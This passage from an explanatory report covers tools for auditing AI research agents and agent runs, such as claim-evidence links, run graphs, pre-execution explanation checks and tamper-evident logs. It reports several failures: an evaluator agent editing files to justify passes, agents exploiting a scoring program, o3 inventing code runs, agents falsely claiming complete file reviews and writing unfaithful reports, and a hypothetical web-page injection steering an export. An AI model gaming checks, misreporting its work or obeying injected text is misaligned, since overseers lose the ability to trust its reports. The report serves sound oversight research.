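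Projects by human researchers also had gaps. The published code for one paper on removing knowledge from language models lacked the experiments behind two sections. Another project included a notebook that would not open because its file was incomplete.

Even a perfect rerun tests only the analysis that the researcher reported. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions. Each reported analysis may be valid by itself. An auditor needs a record of every analysis an agent tried to discover whether it reported only the one it liked.

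### Can the evaluator be trusted?

Human experts applied the same checklists to the 30 projects, and MechEvalAgent agreed with more than 80% of their verdicts. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 issues they missed.

The agreement figure is high partly because most checks passed. The checklist has about 20 items per project, which gives roughly 600 verdicts in all. If each of the 87 failures concerns one item, an evaluator that passed everything would agree with the experts about 85% of the time. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures the experts identified, which is a more informative measure.

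Bai and colleagues tested whether access to the code mattered by using one version of the evaluator that could read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. Both versions marked too many items as failed, probably because they could not confirm that the experiments worked. This is good evidence that an evaluator needs to run code to answer these questions, but reading a report may still be useful for other purposes.

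Some of the 51 further issues are clear errors, like the undisclosed use of 20 examples, but others may be matters of interpretation. For example, MechEvalAgent counted blocks of code as redundant when an agent had copied them to process new inputs. The experts did not, and the two agreed on this item in only 30% to 40% of projects. The evaluation procedure also tends to find more issues, because a project fails an item if it fails in any one of three runs. When Bai and colleagues required two failures out of three, agreement rose to 89.4%.

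The human standard is uncertain too. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer, so the study can't show how often two experts would have disagreed. The same three people rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's explanations, which scored above 4.7 out of 5. Independent reviewers might have given lower scores.

The experts also found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one project on multilingual instructions, an agent had reported +0.13 as a neuron's overall contribution. The code and the number were both real, but the number came from the translation task alone.

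MechEvalAgent can also damage the evidence it is supposed to check. In early tests, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although it had been instructed not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. Stricter instructions mostly solved the problem, but MechEvalAgent still occasionally altered code it had copied for a rerun. An auditor should therefore compare the files with the originals before relying on a rerun.

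The agent that repeats an experiment uses the same model as the agent that first ran it, so both may have memorized the same published circuit. A separate agent checks the replication for facts from outside the project, but it runs on Claude Code, like the rest of MechEvalAgent. Tan, one of MechEvalAgent's developers, acknowledged that they did not know how to evaluate it.

MechEvalAgent's findings therefore need evidence of their own. It stores its code, output and logs in a notebook and gives a short reason for each verdict. For the acronym project, a person can open the original code, find the line that selects the first 20 examples and confirm the problem within minutes. A verdict that a finding "generalises" takes more work to check, because the person also has to decide whether the example the evaluator chose was a fair test.

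## AI-written research reports that link claims to code, logs and papers

A research report makes several kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence. One sentence gives a number from an experiment, another cites earlier work, and a third explains what the two mean together. Kosmos and ScientistOne both write reports that link claims to evidence, but their developers tested them in very different ways.

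### Kosmos: a citation for every statement

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research question from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. The system divides this work among about 200 runs of two agents, one that analyses data and one that searches the literature.

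The agents share information through a world model, a structured record of what the run has found so far:

1. Kosmos starts up to ten analysis and search tasks in parallel.
2. It adds summaries of the results to the world model.
3. It queries the world model to choose the next tasks, and the cycle repeats.
4. When Kosmos considers the question answered, it writes three or four reports on its main findings.

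Every statement and figure in a Kosmos report must cite either a paper that the search agent found or a notebook that the analysis agent wrote. The company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), goes further by making a claim about influence. It says that users can trace every conclusion to the lines of code or passages that "inspired it". But Kosmos plans its work from summaries in the world model, so a claim could come from a faulty summary and still cite the original notebook, like the relayed citations in deep research systems.

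People can also shape a report in ways that its links don't record. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the researchers found the report from cycle 8 more cohesive. They wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and Kosmos generated the final report from these and the agent runs of all 35 cycles. A reader can check the analyses in the notebooks, but the notebooks don't show that the researchers chose the report's storyline.

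### What the evaluation of Kosmos measured

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge them. The paper gives percentages, and the counts in this table are the ones that fit them:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | What the evaluators did |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | Analysed the same dataset with their own code |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | Searched the literature for support |
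| Synthesis | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | Decided whether the statement followed from the report, assuming that the facts behind it were correct |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | |

The evaluators did not see the code or papers behind the statements and were instructed not to open the links in the report. The study therefore measured whether the statements were true or, for synthesis, reasonable, but not whether the links supported them. A true statement would count as accurate even if its citation led to the wrong notebook.

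Hiding the evidence also had an advantage, because an independent analysis can catch errors in the agent's own analysis. In one statement, the agent reported a very strong correlation between carnosine and a group of fats in the brains of mice. The evaluator found only a weak, non-significant one and suspected that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. If so, the agent's notebook would contain the strong correlation, and the link would support a false claim. Evaluators would still have to open the links to check that they lead to the right evidence.

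Each report has about 25 claims, so a run produces roughly 75 to 100. At ten minutes per claim, checking them all would take 12 to 17 hours, which is longer than the run itself.

The accuracy figures are also for a version that Edison has replaced, which *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls "Legacy Kosmos". The new version keeps the world model but puts it into a persistent agent that writes its own code and discusses the work with the user. *How We Built Kosmos* gives no accuracy figures for the new version.

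### ScientistOne: different evidence for different claims

ScientistOne, which Google researchers described in May 2026, carries out computational research and writes complete papers about it. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, designed it to meet a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence, which requires a recorded path from every claim to a source. The standard distinguishes four types of claim:

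| Type of claim | Evidence that the standard requires | How ScientistOne checks its draft |
|---|---|---|
| Citation: "Smith et al. showed X" | The cited work exists and its content matches the description | An LLM judge compares the claim with the work's abstract |
| Numerical: "achieves 87.3%" | A recorded output, such as a line in an experiment log | Software compares the two numbers |
| Methodological: "we use a 3-layer network" | The code that implements the method | The description must overlap with the wording of the experiment log |
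| Conclusion: "outperforms the baseline by 5%" | Other claims, and reasoning that someone can verify | No separate check, although an earlier step looks for exaggeration |

The checks cover less than the standard requires. An abstract often leaves out the conditions under which a result holds, and the method described in a log may not be the one the code implements.

ScientistOne links claims to evidence as it writes:

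1. **Tag.** A model reads the experiment log, scores, code and literature notes. It writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to an artifact, such as a line in the log.
2. **Validate.** Software applies fixed rules to the tags. For example, every artifact must exist, and the main score must match the score of the best run.
3. **Criticise.** A model looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and missing comparisons.
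4. **Rewrite.** A model corrects, softens or drops the claims that failed. Steps 2 to 4 run at most twice, and ScientistOne abandons the paper if too few claims have support.
5. **Draft.** A model writes the paper section by section and tags each sentence that contains a number or citation.
6. **Verify.** ScientistOne runs the checks in the table, because rounding and rewording can introduce new errors. A model then rewrites or removes the sentences that failed and deletes all the tags.

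In *Science One Framework*, Google's announcement of the system, Meng and Pfister (2026) contrast this method with adding links after the paper is finished. Changing a claim to fit its source is also the reverse of post-rationalisation. But a tag is only the model's declaration and doesn't show that the log line influenced the claim.

ScientistOne's papers contained 639 tagged numbers, and 627 (98.1%) were within 5% of a number in the log line they cited. The researchers inspected the other 12 and found at most four real errors. Inspecting only the failures could not reveal wrong numbers among the 627 that passed, and a 5% margin is generous for these tasks. On one task, ScientistOne's solution cost 618.08 and a competing system's cost 620.09, a difference of 0.3%, so the check would have accepted either number in place of the other.

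### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also designed an audit for finished papers that works on any system's output. It has four checks:

- **Score verification** runs the submitted code again and compares the result with the main score in the paper.
- **Specification violation** has five LLM judges look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. A majority decides.
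- **Reference verification** looks up every reference in scholarly databases.
- **Method-code alignment** has LLM judges compare the method section with the code, again by majority vote.

ScientistOne and four other systems each wrote 15 papers, three on each of five problems in computer systems research. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Score verification covers only 12 papers per system because scores on one problem depend on hardware speed.

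| System | Scores verified | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

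A number can come from a real experiment and still be wrong for the paper. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment with a different version of the code. If the paper had linked to that experiment's log, a simple comparison of the numbers would have found a match. ScientistOne prevents this error by requiring the main score to match the best run.

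An accurate score does not guarantee an accurate description either. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the rerun, but most of the algorithm it described was missing from the code. Similarly, in ScientistOne's one mismatch, the paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

The comparison is less even than it looks in the table, because the other four systems were not designed for these tasks. Google's team modified or created 16 files to adapt AI Scientist-v2, and advises against including that system in comparisons of rule violations and method-code alignment. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them separately. The lowest rate of score verification, 42%, is therefore partly due to how poorly these systems fitted the test.

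### Did tagging claims early make the difference?

Meng and colleagues conclude that systems produce more verifiable papers when they link claims to evidence while writing. For references, the results support a simpler explanation, that systems invent fewer references when they retrieve them through a search. ScientistOne takes every reference from a database search and invented none. AI Scientist-v2 also retrieves its references before writing and invented none, although it doesn't tag its claims. DeepScientist had search tools and instructions to use them, but it never called them in its 15 writing runs, and 21% of its references were invented.

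AutoResearchClaw's three invented references were the same entry in three papers. The entry cited a real paper under the wrong title and came from a list that people had compiled by hand.

Tagging may have helped more with scores and descriptions of methods, but the evidence is indirect because the study compares complete systems that differ in many ways. AI-Researcher, which doesn't use such tags, described its methods correctly in 12 of 15 papers, only two fewer than ScientistOne. Running ScientistOne with and without tags would test the effect of tagging more directly.

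### A team that audits its own system

The same team wrote the standard, built ScientistOne to meet it and designed the audit, which partly explains ScientistOne's good results. For example, ScientistOne discards solutions flagged for rule violations before it writes a paper, so it had already screened its work for one of the four problems the audit checks for.

One exploit shows how much the results depend on the audit's rules. In a task about arranging tables, three systems wrote code that moved values between columns to raise the score, and the scoring program did not detect it. Three or more of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher's code, so it counts as a violation. Only two flagged DeepScientist's code and one flagged ScientistOne's, so neither counts. The researchers disclose this and apply the majority rule to every system. But ScientistOne's score of zero violations means only that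 no paper of its was flagged by a majority of judges, and at least one of its programs contained the exploit.

People reviewed every failure that the first three checks reported and removed the false alarms. They did not systematically look for failures that the checks had missed, and Meng and colleagues expect the true failure rates to be higher for all the systems. The reference check also tests only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

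Even the number of references is unclear. The audit counts 337 for ScientistOne, but the paper's statistics show an average of 55 bibliography entries per paper, which would total about 830. An outside team could provide stronger evidence by running its own tasks and checks.

### What a later reader still has

Because ScientistOne deletes its tags, the finished paper no longer shows which log line supports which number. A reader with the code can run it again to check the main score. For any other number, the reader has to search the experiment log for the right line. A later reader also can't repeat the check of the 639 numbers from the paper alone, because that check relies on the tags. The audit's four checks work on any system because they don't use tags.

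Another model that reads the finished paper, such as a research agent, gets the claim without the link to its evidence, so its notes can cite only the paper.

ScientistOne could avoid cluttering the text with tags by publishing them in a separate file that lists each claim with its log line, along with an unaltered copy of the log. Kosmos keeps its links in the report, which is more convenient, but its notebooks are on Edison's platform, so the links work only while the company maintains the platform and gives the reader access.

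### Auditing the steps before the final paper

A project can also go wrong before anyone writes the paper, for instance when an agent changes its method but keeps the old description. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, call an uncorrected mismatch between a claim and its evidence "claim drift". They look for it at three points:

- **From source to idea.** Does the cited work support the reason given for the design?
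- **From idea to code.** Did the experiment test the method that the report describes?
- **From experiment to claim.** Do the results support the conclusion as worded?

The XCIENTIST system keeps the source passages, design changes and test results throughout a project. In one project, it planned to add corrections to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but its first version replaced the model. Reporting the result as a test of the added corrections would have been claim drift, because that version did not test corrections to the existing model. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections.

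Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST and three other systems on three machine-learning projects. They labelled each claim as supported, mismatched or unverifiable, and calculated

claim drift rate = (mismatched + unverifiable) / all claims

The rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST and from 10% to 100% for the others, depending on the project and the point checked. Most of the difference came from unverifiable claims, so the name of the measure is misleading. GPT-6 Astra then reassessed the 198 unverifiable cases with web access and a wider search for evidence. This table adds up the published counts, in which one claim can appear more than once:

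| System | Cases | Mismatched at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatched after reassessment | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) | 9 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) | 7 |

At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches. The wider search found more mismatches in EvoScientist's claims, which suggests that errors had been missed because of poor records. But it also found support for 113 of the 172 unverifiable cases from the three other systems. So a missing record is a reason to look further, but only weak evidence that a claim is false.

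The automated labels may be too harsh. People reviewed 20 selected cases and changed six labels, all to "supported", mostly after finding records that the automated audit did not have. Like Google's team, Wang and colleagues audited their own system. They also judged each system on the claims it made, so a system that makes modest claims has an advantage.

### Checking papers against their repositories

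In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited reports from AutoSOTA, a system they had not built, which tries to improve on published AI models. AutoSOTA has released 188 repositories of reports, code and results, but Shen and colleagues could check only 96. In 79 of the others, the dataset or trained model was unavailable, and the rest lacked the code or the report.

Three of the researchers checked the problems AI models had found in the 96 repositories, and inspected the repositories where the models had found none. They concluded that 28 repositories had at least one mismatch between the report and the code. The most common was code that differed substantially from the described method (10 cases), followed by test data leaking into training or tuning (7 cases). One repository contained results written directly into the code, and none had an invented dataset.

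Only 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported results, and eight of those 33 had a mismatch between report and code. Checking only whether the results reproduced would have missed these mismatches. In a separate example, a report credited an improvement to one technique, but the code that ran used another.

A failed rerun doesn't prove that a result is false either. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun reached only 30.66 because the auditors could not run the full method. The file that should have contained the trained model held a web page instead.

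Shen and colleagues also built ReAgent, which automates these checks. Like MechEvalAgent, it reads and runs the code. It first turns each claim into a structured record of the method, data, settings and reported result, then looks for the corresponding code. A second stage runs the experiments and stores the commands, settings and output with the claim. ReAgent is allowed to fix small problems such as file paths, but not to change the method.

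ReAgent correctly judged whether report and code matched in 78.1% of the repositories, only a little better than the 70.8% it would have achieved by saying that every repository matched. Its published scores imply that it flagged 39 repositories, of which 23 had a real mismatch, and missed five others. It is therefore useful for choosing which repositories a person should inspect, but too unreliable to make the final judgment. It did better at judging whether results were reproducible, and was correct 90.6% of the time.

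### Why synthesis claims are the hardest to link

Synthesis statements were the least accurate type in the Kosmos evaluation. With only 19 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The figure is also optimistic, because the evaluators assumed that the underlying facts were correct. Suppose that a conclusion depends on two data analysis statements, each with an 85.5% chance of being accurate, and that the reasoning has a 57.9% chance of being sound. If these chances are independent, then

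0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.42

Both facts and the reasoning would be right only about 42% of the time.

A notebook can contain the number that a data analysis claim reports, but usually no artifact contains the step from the facts a synthesis claim links to and its conclusion. In the mouse study, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of brain lipids in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that this shift was an adaptation that could help protect cell membranes in the cold. The evaluator accepted the numbers, as instructed, but rejected the conclusion because the difference might be too small to matter.

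A claim can link to a real analysis that can't settle it, because the evidence needed doesn't exist. Kosmos's conclusion in the same study was that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making more from scratch. This was based on a lack of correlation between the nucleotides and their raw materials. But the data recorded their levels at only one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues point out that settling the question would require measurements over time.

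Claims about causes have a similar problem. XCIENTIST designed a memory system for AI agents that raised an answer-quality score from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% fewer tokens. The records support that improvement, but they don't fully show which parts of the design produced it, because some parts were never tested by removing them.

The Chain-of-Evidence standard requires verifiable reasoning for conclusions, but its example is a 5% advantage over a baseline, which software can check by arithmetic alone. A phrase like "near-optimal" is much harder to check, and Meng and colleagues report that claims of this kind got past ScientistOne's verifier.

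XCIENTIST's results seem to point the other way. Only 8 of 137 experiment-to-claim cases (5.8%) were mismatched or unverifiable, compared with 13 of 103 source-to-idea cases (12.6%). One reason may be that XCIENTIST limits its conclusions to what it tested. For example, it reported that one of its models had the lowest error on two benchmarks but did worse than existing methods on a third. The step from source to idea is also a kind of synthesis, since it applies what a paper found under certain conditions to a new design.

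A useful record for a synthesis claim would list the claims that the synthesis depends on, the comparison that justifies the conclusion and any results that count against it. For the brain lipids, that record would include the untreated control mice, whose level of 30.6% was between those of the other two groups and not significantly different from either.

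## Records of agent runs that lead from a claim to the action behind it

Agents often leave behind only changed files and their own report, which can describe actions that never took place. In 2025, Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it often claimed to have run Python code in conversations where it had no tool to run it. When users challenged these claims, the model often defended them by making up more details. In one case, it wrote that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

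Anyone who knew that o3 had no such tool could reject its claims. False claims are harder to spot when an agent has tools and did part of the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set fitted into the models' context windows. Software counted a file as read if a tool call returned even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file.

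In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one session, a developer reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist, but the errors returned when the developer restarted the server. The new code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, so a check for the edit alone would have confirmed its report. Agents that continue the work in a later session also rely on such reports.

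Comparing a report with a record of the run can catch many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the preceding actions and guidance on common types of false claim. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1 (F1 averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports), about 13 points higher than the same model scored with a one-sentence request. The researchers developed the guidance and labelled the reports themselves, so the detector might agree less well with another team's labels.

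The record has to come from outside the agent. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a program loads a planted file by mistake because it has the same name as a software library. One agent reported that the planted file had never run, but independent logs showed that it had run 19 times. The final state of the folder was also unreliable, because some agents deleted or overwrote the marker that the planted code left, and one agent wrote its own report to the marker's location although the code had not run.

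### LEDGER: a graph built alongside the run

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that records an agent's session and connects the agent's claims to the work behind them. It runs as a "sidecar", a separate program next to the agent, and doesn't depend on the agent to report its own actions. The prototype works with OpenAI's coding agent Codex:

1. **Capture.** Codex triggers LEDGER at fixed points, such as before and after a tool call. LEDGER saves the data from each point and copies the session transcript unchanged.
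2. **Trace records.** Software sorts the transcript into messages, tool calls, tool results and other records, each with a link to the original. It marks missing or unfamiliar entries instead of silently dropping them.
3. **Evidence nodes.** A model, the tracer agent, groups these records into units of work. A command and its output form one node, for example. Files, tables, plots and code changes become artifact nodes.
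4. **Workflow nodes.** The tracer agent groups the evidence nodes into phases of the task: context, planning, inspection, execution, validation and claims.
5. **Edges.** The tracer agent links the nodes with six types of connection.

The examples in this table show how each type could apply to an analysis of air-quality data:

| Edge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The user's request for hourly averages frames the analysis plan |
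| Uses | A step takes an artifact as input | The script uses the data file |
| Produces | A step creates or changes something | Running the script produces a table |
| Informs | A result shapes a later decision | A preview of the file informs the cleaning plan |
| Checked by | A later step tests a change or result | The table is checked by a command that displays it |
| Supports | Evidence justifies a claim or choice | The table supports the claim about the peak hour |

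### From the reported pattern back to the data file

In one of Kim and colleagues' two examples, Codex with GPT-5.5 analysed hourly sensor readings. It had to clean the data, calculate each pollutant's average for every hour of the day and identify the peak hours. It produced a report, a plot, a table of hourly averages and a table of missing values. A reviewer who doubts a peak hour can work backwards:

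1. The final claim leads to the report, the hourly table and the plot.
2. The table leads to the successful run of the script that produced it.
3. Before that run come several changes to the script and a failed run. The first version needed an optional software package that was not installed.
4. The creation of the script leads back to the cleaning plan, and the plan to the commands with which the agent previewed the file, counted its rows and looked at its last rows.
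5. These commands lead to the original data file.

This path is useful because a wrong average can look reasonable. Suppose that the file uses −200 as a code for a missing reading, and that one hour has 49 real readings with an average of 300 and one missing reading. If the script treats the code as a measurement, the average is

(49 × 300 − 200) / 50 = 290

The hourly table would not reveal the error, but the reviewer could find it in the script, and the table of missing values would show where to look. The failed run is also worth checking. A command for formatting a table in the report caused the failure, so the repair should not have changed the calculation, and the reviewer can open the changes to confirm this.

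In the other example, an agent working on NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, added a function that finds a shortest path through a given series of points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final report mentioned one passing run, but a reviewer can see from the trace that the first run tested the paths and the later test covered the safeguard.

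### Recorded facts and inferred links

Kim and colleagues distinguish the trace records from the graph built on them. The trace records come from fixed parsing rules, so the same transcript gives the same records. The graph's evidence nodes, workflow nodes and edges are a model's interpretation and can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. For instance, the tracer agent might link a claim to a table that the script produced before a repair.

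The dashboard therefore lets reviewers open the original records and the tracer agent's own model calls, so they can tell a mistake in the work from a mistake in the graph. But they may not notice when the graph is missing a connection. The tracer agent identifies files from the text of commands and their output, so it could overlook a file that a script writes if neither the command nor its output names the file. Codex's hooks, where LEDGER captures data, can also miss some tool calls, so Kim and colleagues treat the copied transcript as the main source.

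A record can be parsed reliably and still contain a false claim. If the transcript includes a message from the agent saying "all tests pass", the record proves only that the agent wrote it. To confirm that the tests passed, the reviewer needs the record of the test command and its output.

The evidence for LEDGER is these two worked examples, which its developers reviewed themselves. They did not measure how many edges were correct or whether reviewers found more errors with the graph. They propose rebuilding the graph of the same session several times to see whether the nodes and edges stay the same. That would measure stability but not correctness, because a tracer agent could make the same mistake every time. For a stronger test, researchers could plant known errors in a set of sessions, give some reviewers LEDGER and others the plain transcript, and compare the errors found, the false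 alarms and the time taken.

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which would add a reliability signal to a record like this. The signal could come from replaying the run, checking that tracked facts stay consistent, or checking the run against a list of rules that a good run should follow. Chaduvula and colleagues also treat an agent's stated reasoning as a self-report, which a system should compare with the actions, tool outputs and state changes that followed, flagging any mismatch.

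Chaduvula and colleagues tested the last option on two agent benchmarks with a method based on Docent. An LLM judge marked rule violations in each run without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This suggests that these marks can help locate failures, but it doesn't show that the packet as a whole helps an auditor check an explanation.

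### Checking a stated reason before a tool runs

LEDGER helps people after an agent has acted. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes checking part of the agent's explanation before a tool call takes effect. The agent fills in a form about the proposed action, and a server compares the entries with facts it holds independently. Several comparisons use hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a text or file.

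| What the agent states | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|
| Purpose and type of operation | A record of what the user asked for |
| Tool | A list of approved tools and those eligible for this request |
| Target, amounts, data fields and destination | The actual tool call and the limits of the user's request |
| Permissions and policy rules | The current policy |
| Risk level | The server's own rating |
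| Untrusted content in the agent's input | The server's record of the source, with its hash |
| Supporting records | Current hashes of the request, policy and tool call |

For quantities, the rule is

actual amount ≤ stated amount ≤ permitted amount

Suppose a user allows an agent to export at most 100 customer records. If the agent states a limit of 80 and its tool call requests 60, the amounts pass the server's check. If the call requests 90, the server denies it because it exceeds the stated limit. If the stated limit and the request are both 500, they match, but the server still denies the call because the user allowed only 100.

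The server denies an action if it finds a contradiction of this kind, and sends the action to a person for review if evidence is missing, uncertainty is high or the tool is high-risk. It then applies the strictest of three results: this one, its ordinary permission check and its other controls on the action. A persuasive explanation therefore can't authorize an action that the agent had no permission to take. The server ignores the agent's free-text summary when it decides.

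#### Results with written scenarios and four models

Zhu and Wang first wrote 136 scenarios. The full check denied all 96 with a serious contradiction, sent all 32 with weaker problems to review, and gave the expected result for the eight sound ones. This shows that the software follows its rules, because the same rules defined the expected results.

The simpler versions are more informative. When any written justification was accepted, 62.5% of the serious contradictions got through. Requiring a correctly completed form lowered this only to 57.3%. Comparing the form with the tool call lowered it to 36.5%. Catching the rest required facts from elsewhere, such as the limits of the user's request.

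The researchers then asked four hosted models to complete the form for 12 invented tasks, twice each:

| Model | First attempts with the expected result |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24 of 24 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 24 of 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 7 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 of 24 |

All eight of DeepSeek's misses were failures of the hosting service, whereas Nemotron often produced forms that the software couldn't read. After feedback, the total fell from 71 to 66 of 96, mostly because DeepSeek had four more service failures. The feedback didn't improve the total, but there is little evidence that it made the models worse.

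The server allowed none of the 64 attempts in which the proposed action exceeded what the user had allowed and no honest form could justify it. Part of this success may come from unreadable forms, which the server never allows. The prompt also made the task easier by giving the models the server's facts and telling them to describe the action truthfully. The study had no attacker who adapted to the check, and no action was carried out in any experiment. Zhu and Wang disclose an affiliation with the organization that maintains the related OpenPort software, and they have not released their code or data.

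#### What a matching reason does not prove

An explanation that passes the check shows that the action agrees with the facts on the server, but not why the agent chose that action. A model can choose an action first and then write a form to fit it, which is post-rationalisation of a tool call rather than an answer.

Suppose a user allows an export of 100 customer records for a survey, and the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to choose customers from one town. The agent exports 100 records from that town and gives "customer survey" as the purpose. If the request did not specify how to choose the customers, everything on the form can match what the user allowed. The agent must declare that its input contained the web page, but the server has no independent way to check whether the page influenced the choice.

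The server's facts can also be wrong. If the software that interpreted the request recorded a limit of 1,000 instead of 100, a call for 1,000 records would pass. Human approval adds another risk, because the request or the policy may change while the action is pending. The design requires the server to repeat every check before it executes an approved action, but the experiments did not test this step.

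### Keeping the evidence as the agent saw it

After each decision, the server keeps the form's checkable entries, the facts it compared them with and the result of each comparison. To protect private information, it keeps hashes of the underlying records and leaves out raw untrusted text. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a document is the one the agent saw, but can't recover the document from the hash, so someone must have kept a copy.

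A system should also store a snapshot of each web page that an agent cites, meaning the text as the agent received it, with the address, the time and a hash. If the system stores only the address and the publisher later changes the page, an auditor may reject a claim that the original page supported, or accept one that it did not. If the agent received only part of the page, the snapshot should mark that part.

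The record should also include the original data files, because the transcript that LEDGER keeps may contain only a preview of them. If someone later corrects the air-quality data, rerunning the script could give a different peak hour, and the auditor would not know whether the agent or the new data caused the difference. To repeat the analysis, the auditor needs the original file and the versions of the script and software packages that the agent used. To repeat the agent's decisions, the auditor also needs the model version, its settings and the tool outputs it received.

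*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests making a record whenever information passes into or out of an agent. When the agent reads something, the record would contain the source, a hash of each piece of content and the tool call that produced it. If the agent works through a screen, the record would include a hash of the screenshot. When the agent acts, the record would include the tool, its inputs, where those inputs came from and any approval.

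Such records can take little time and storage. The paper cites measurements of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, so 1,000 events would take up about half a megabyte. The stored pages, files and screenshots need additional space and will usually be much larger.

### A chain of three entries

A snapshot helps only if nobody can quietly replace it. A common protection is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the previous entry's hash:

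h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record at position i, h(i) is the hash stored with it, and H is a function such as SHA-256. H always gives the same output for the same input, and finding a different input with the same output is practically impossible. The first record has no predecessor, so the log in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the fixed word "GENESIS".

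Suppose someone changes the second entry of the following log to hide three failed tests. The four-character hashes are invented; real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

| Entry | Original record | Stored hash | Record after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent edits the date parser | 5a1c | Same | 5a1c |
| 2 | Test run: 3 of 40 fail | 9e07 | Test run: 0 of 40 fail | 41d8 |
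| 3 | Agent reports that the work is complete | c3b2 | Same | 7f60 |

The checking software starts with entry 1, where the computed and stored hashes are both 5a1c. For entry 2, it combines 5a1c with the altered record and gets 41d8. The stored hash is 9e07, so the software reports a mismatch there.

The forger could replace 9e07 with 41d8. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would fail, because its hash depends on entry 2's hash. The software would calculate 7f60 for entry 3 but find c3b2 in the record. If the forger also replaced c3b2 with 7f60, the whole chain would pass.

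One defence is to include a secret key in the calculation, so that a forger without it can't produce valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs that used such a key, including attempts to change, delete and reorder entries. However, none of the attempts removed entries from the end of a log. In the example, deleting entry 3 leaves a valid chain of two. The operator who runs the agent may also hold the key, and could then forge entries.

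The other defence, called anchoring, is to store the latest hash somewhere the operator can't change it. An auditor who had obtained c3b2 from an independent service would notice both the rewritten chain and the missing last entry. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a safety system for robots, points out that the time between anchors determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. It suggests anchoring after every sensitive action in high-risk uses and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

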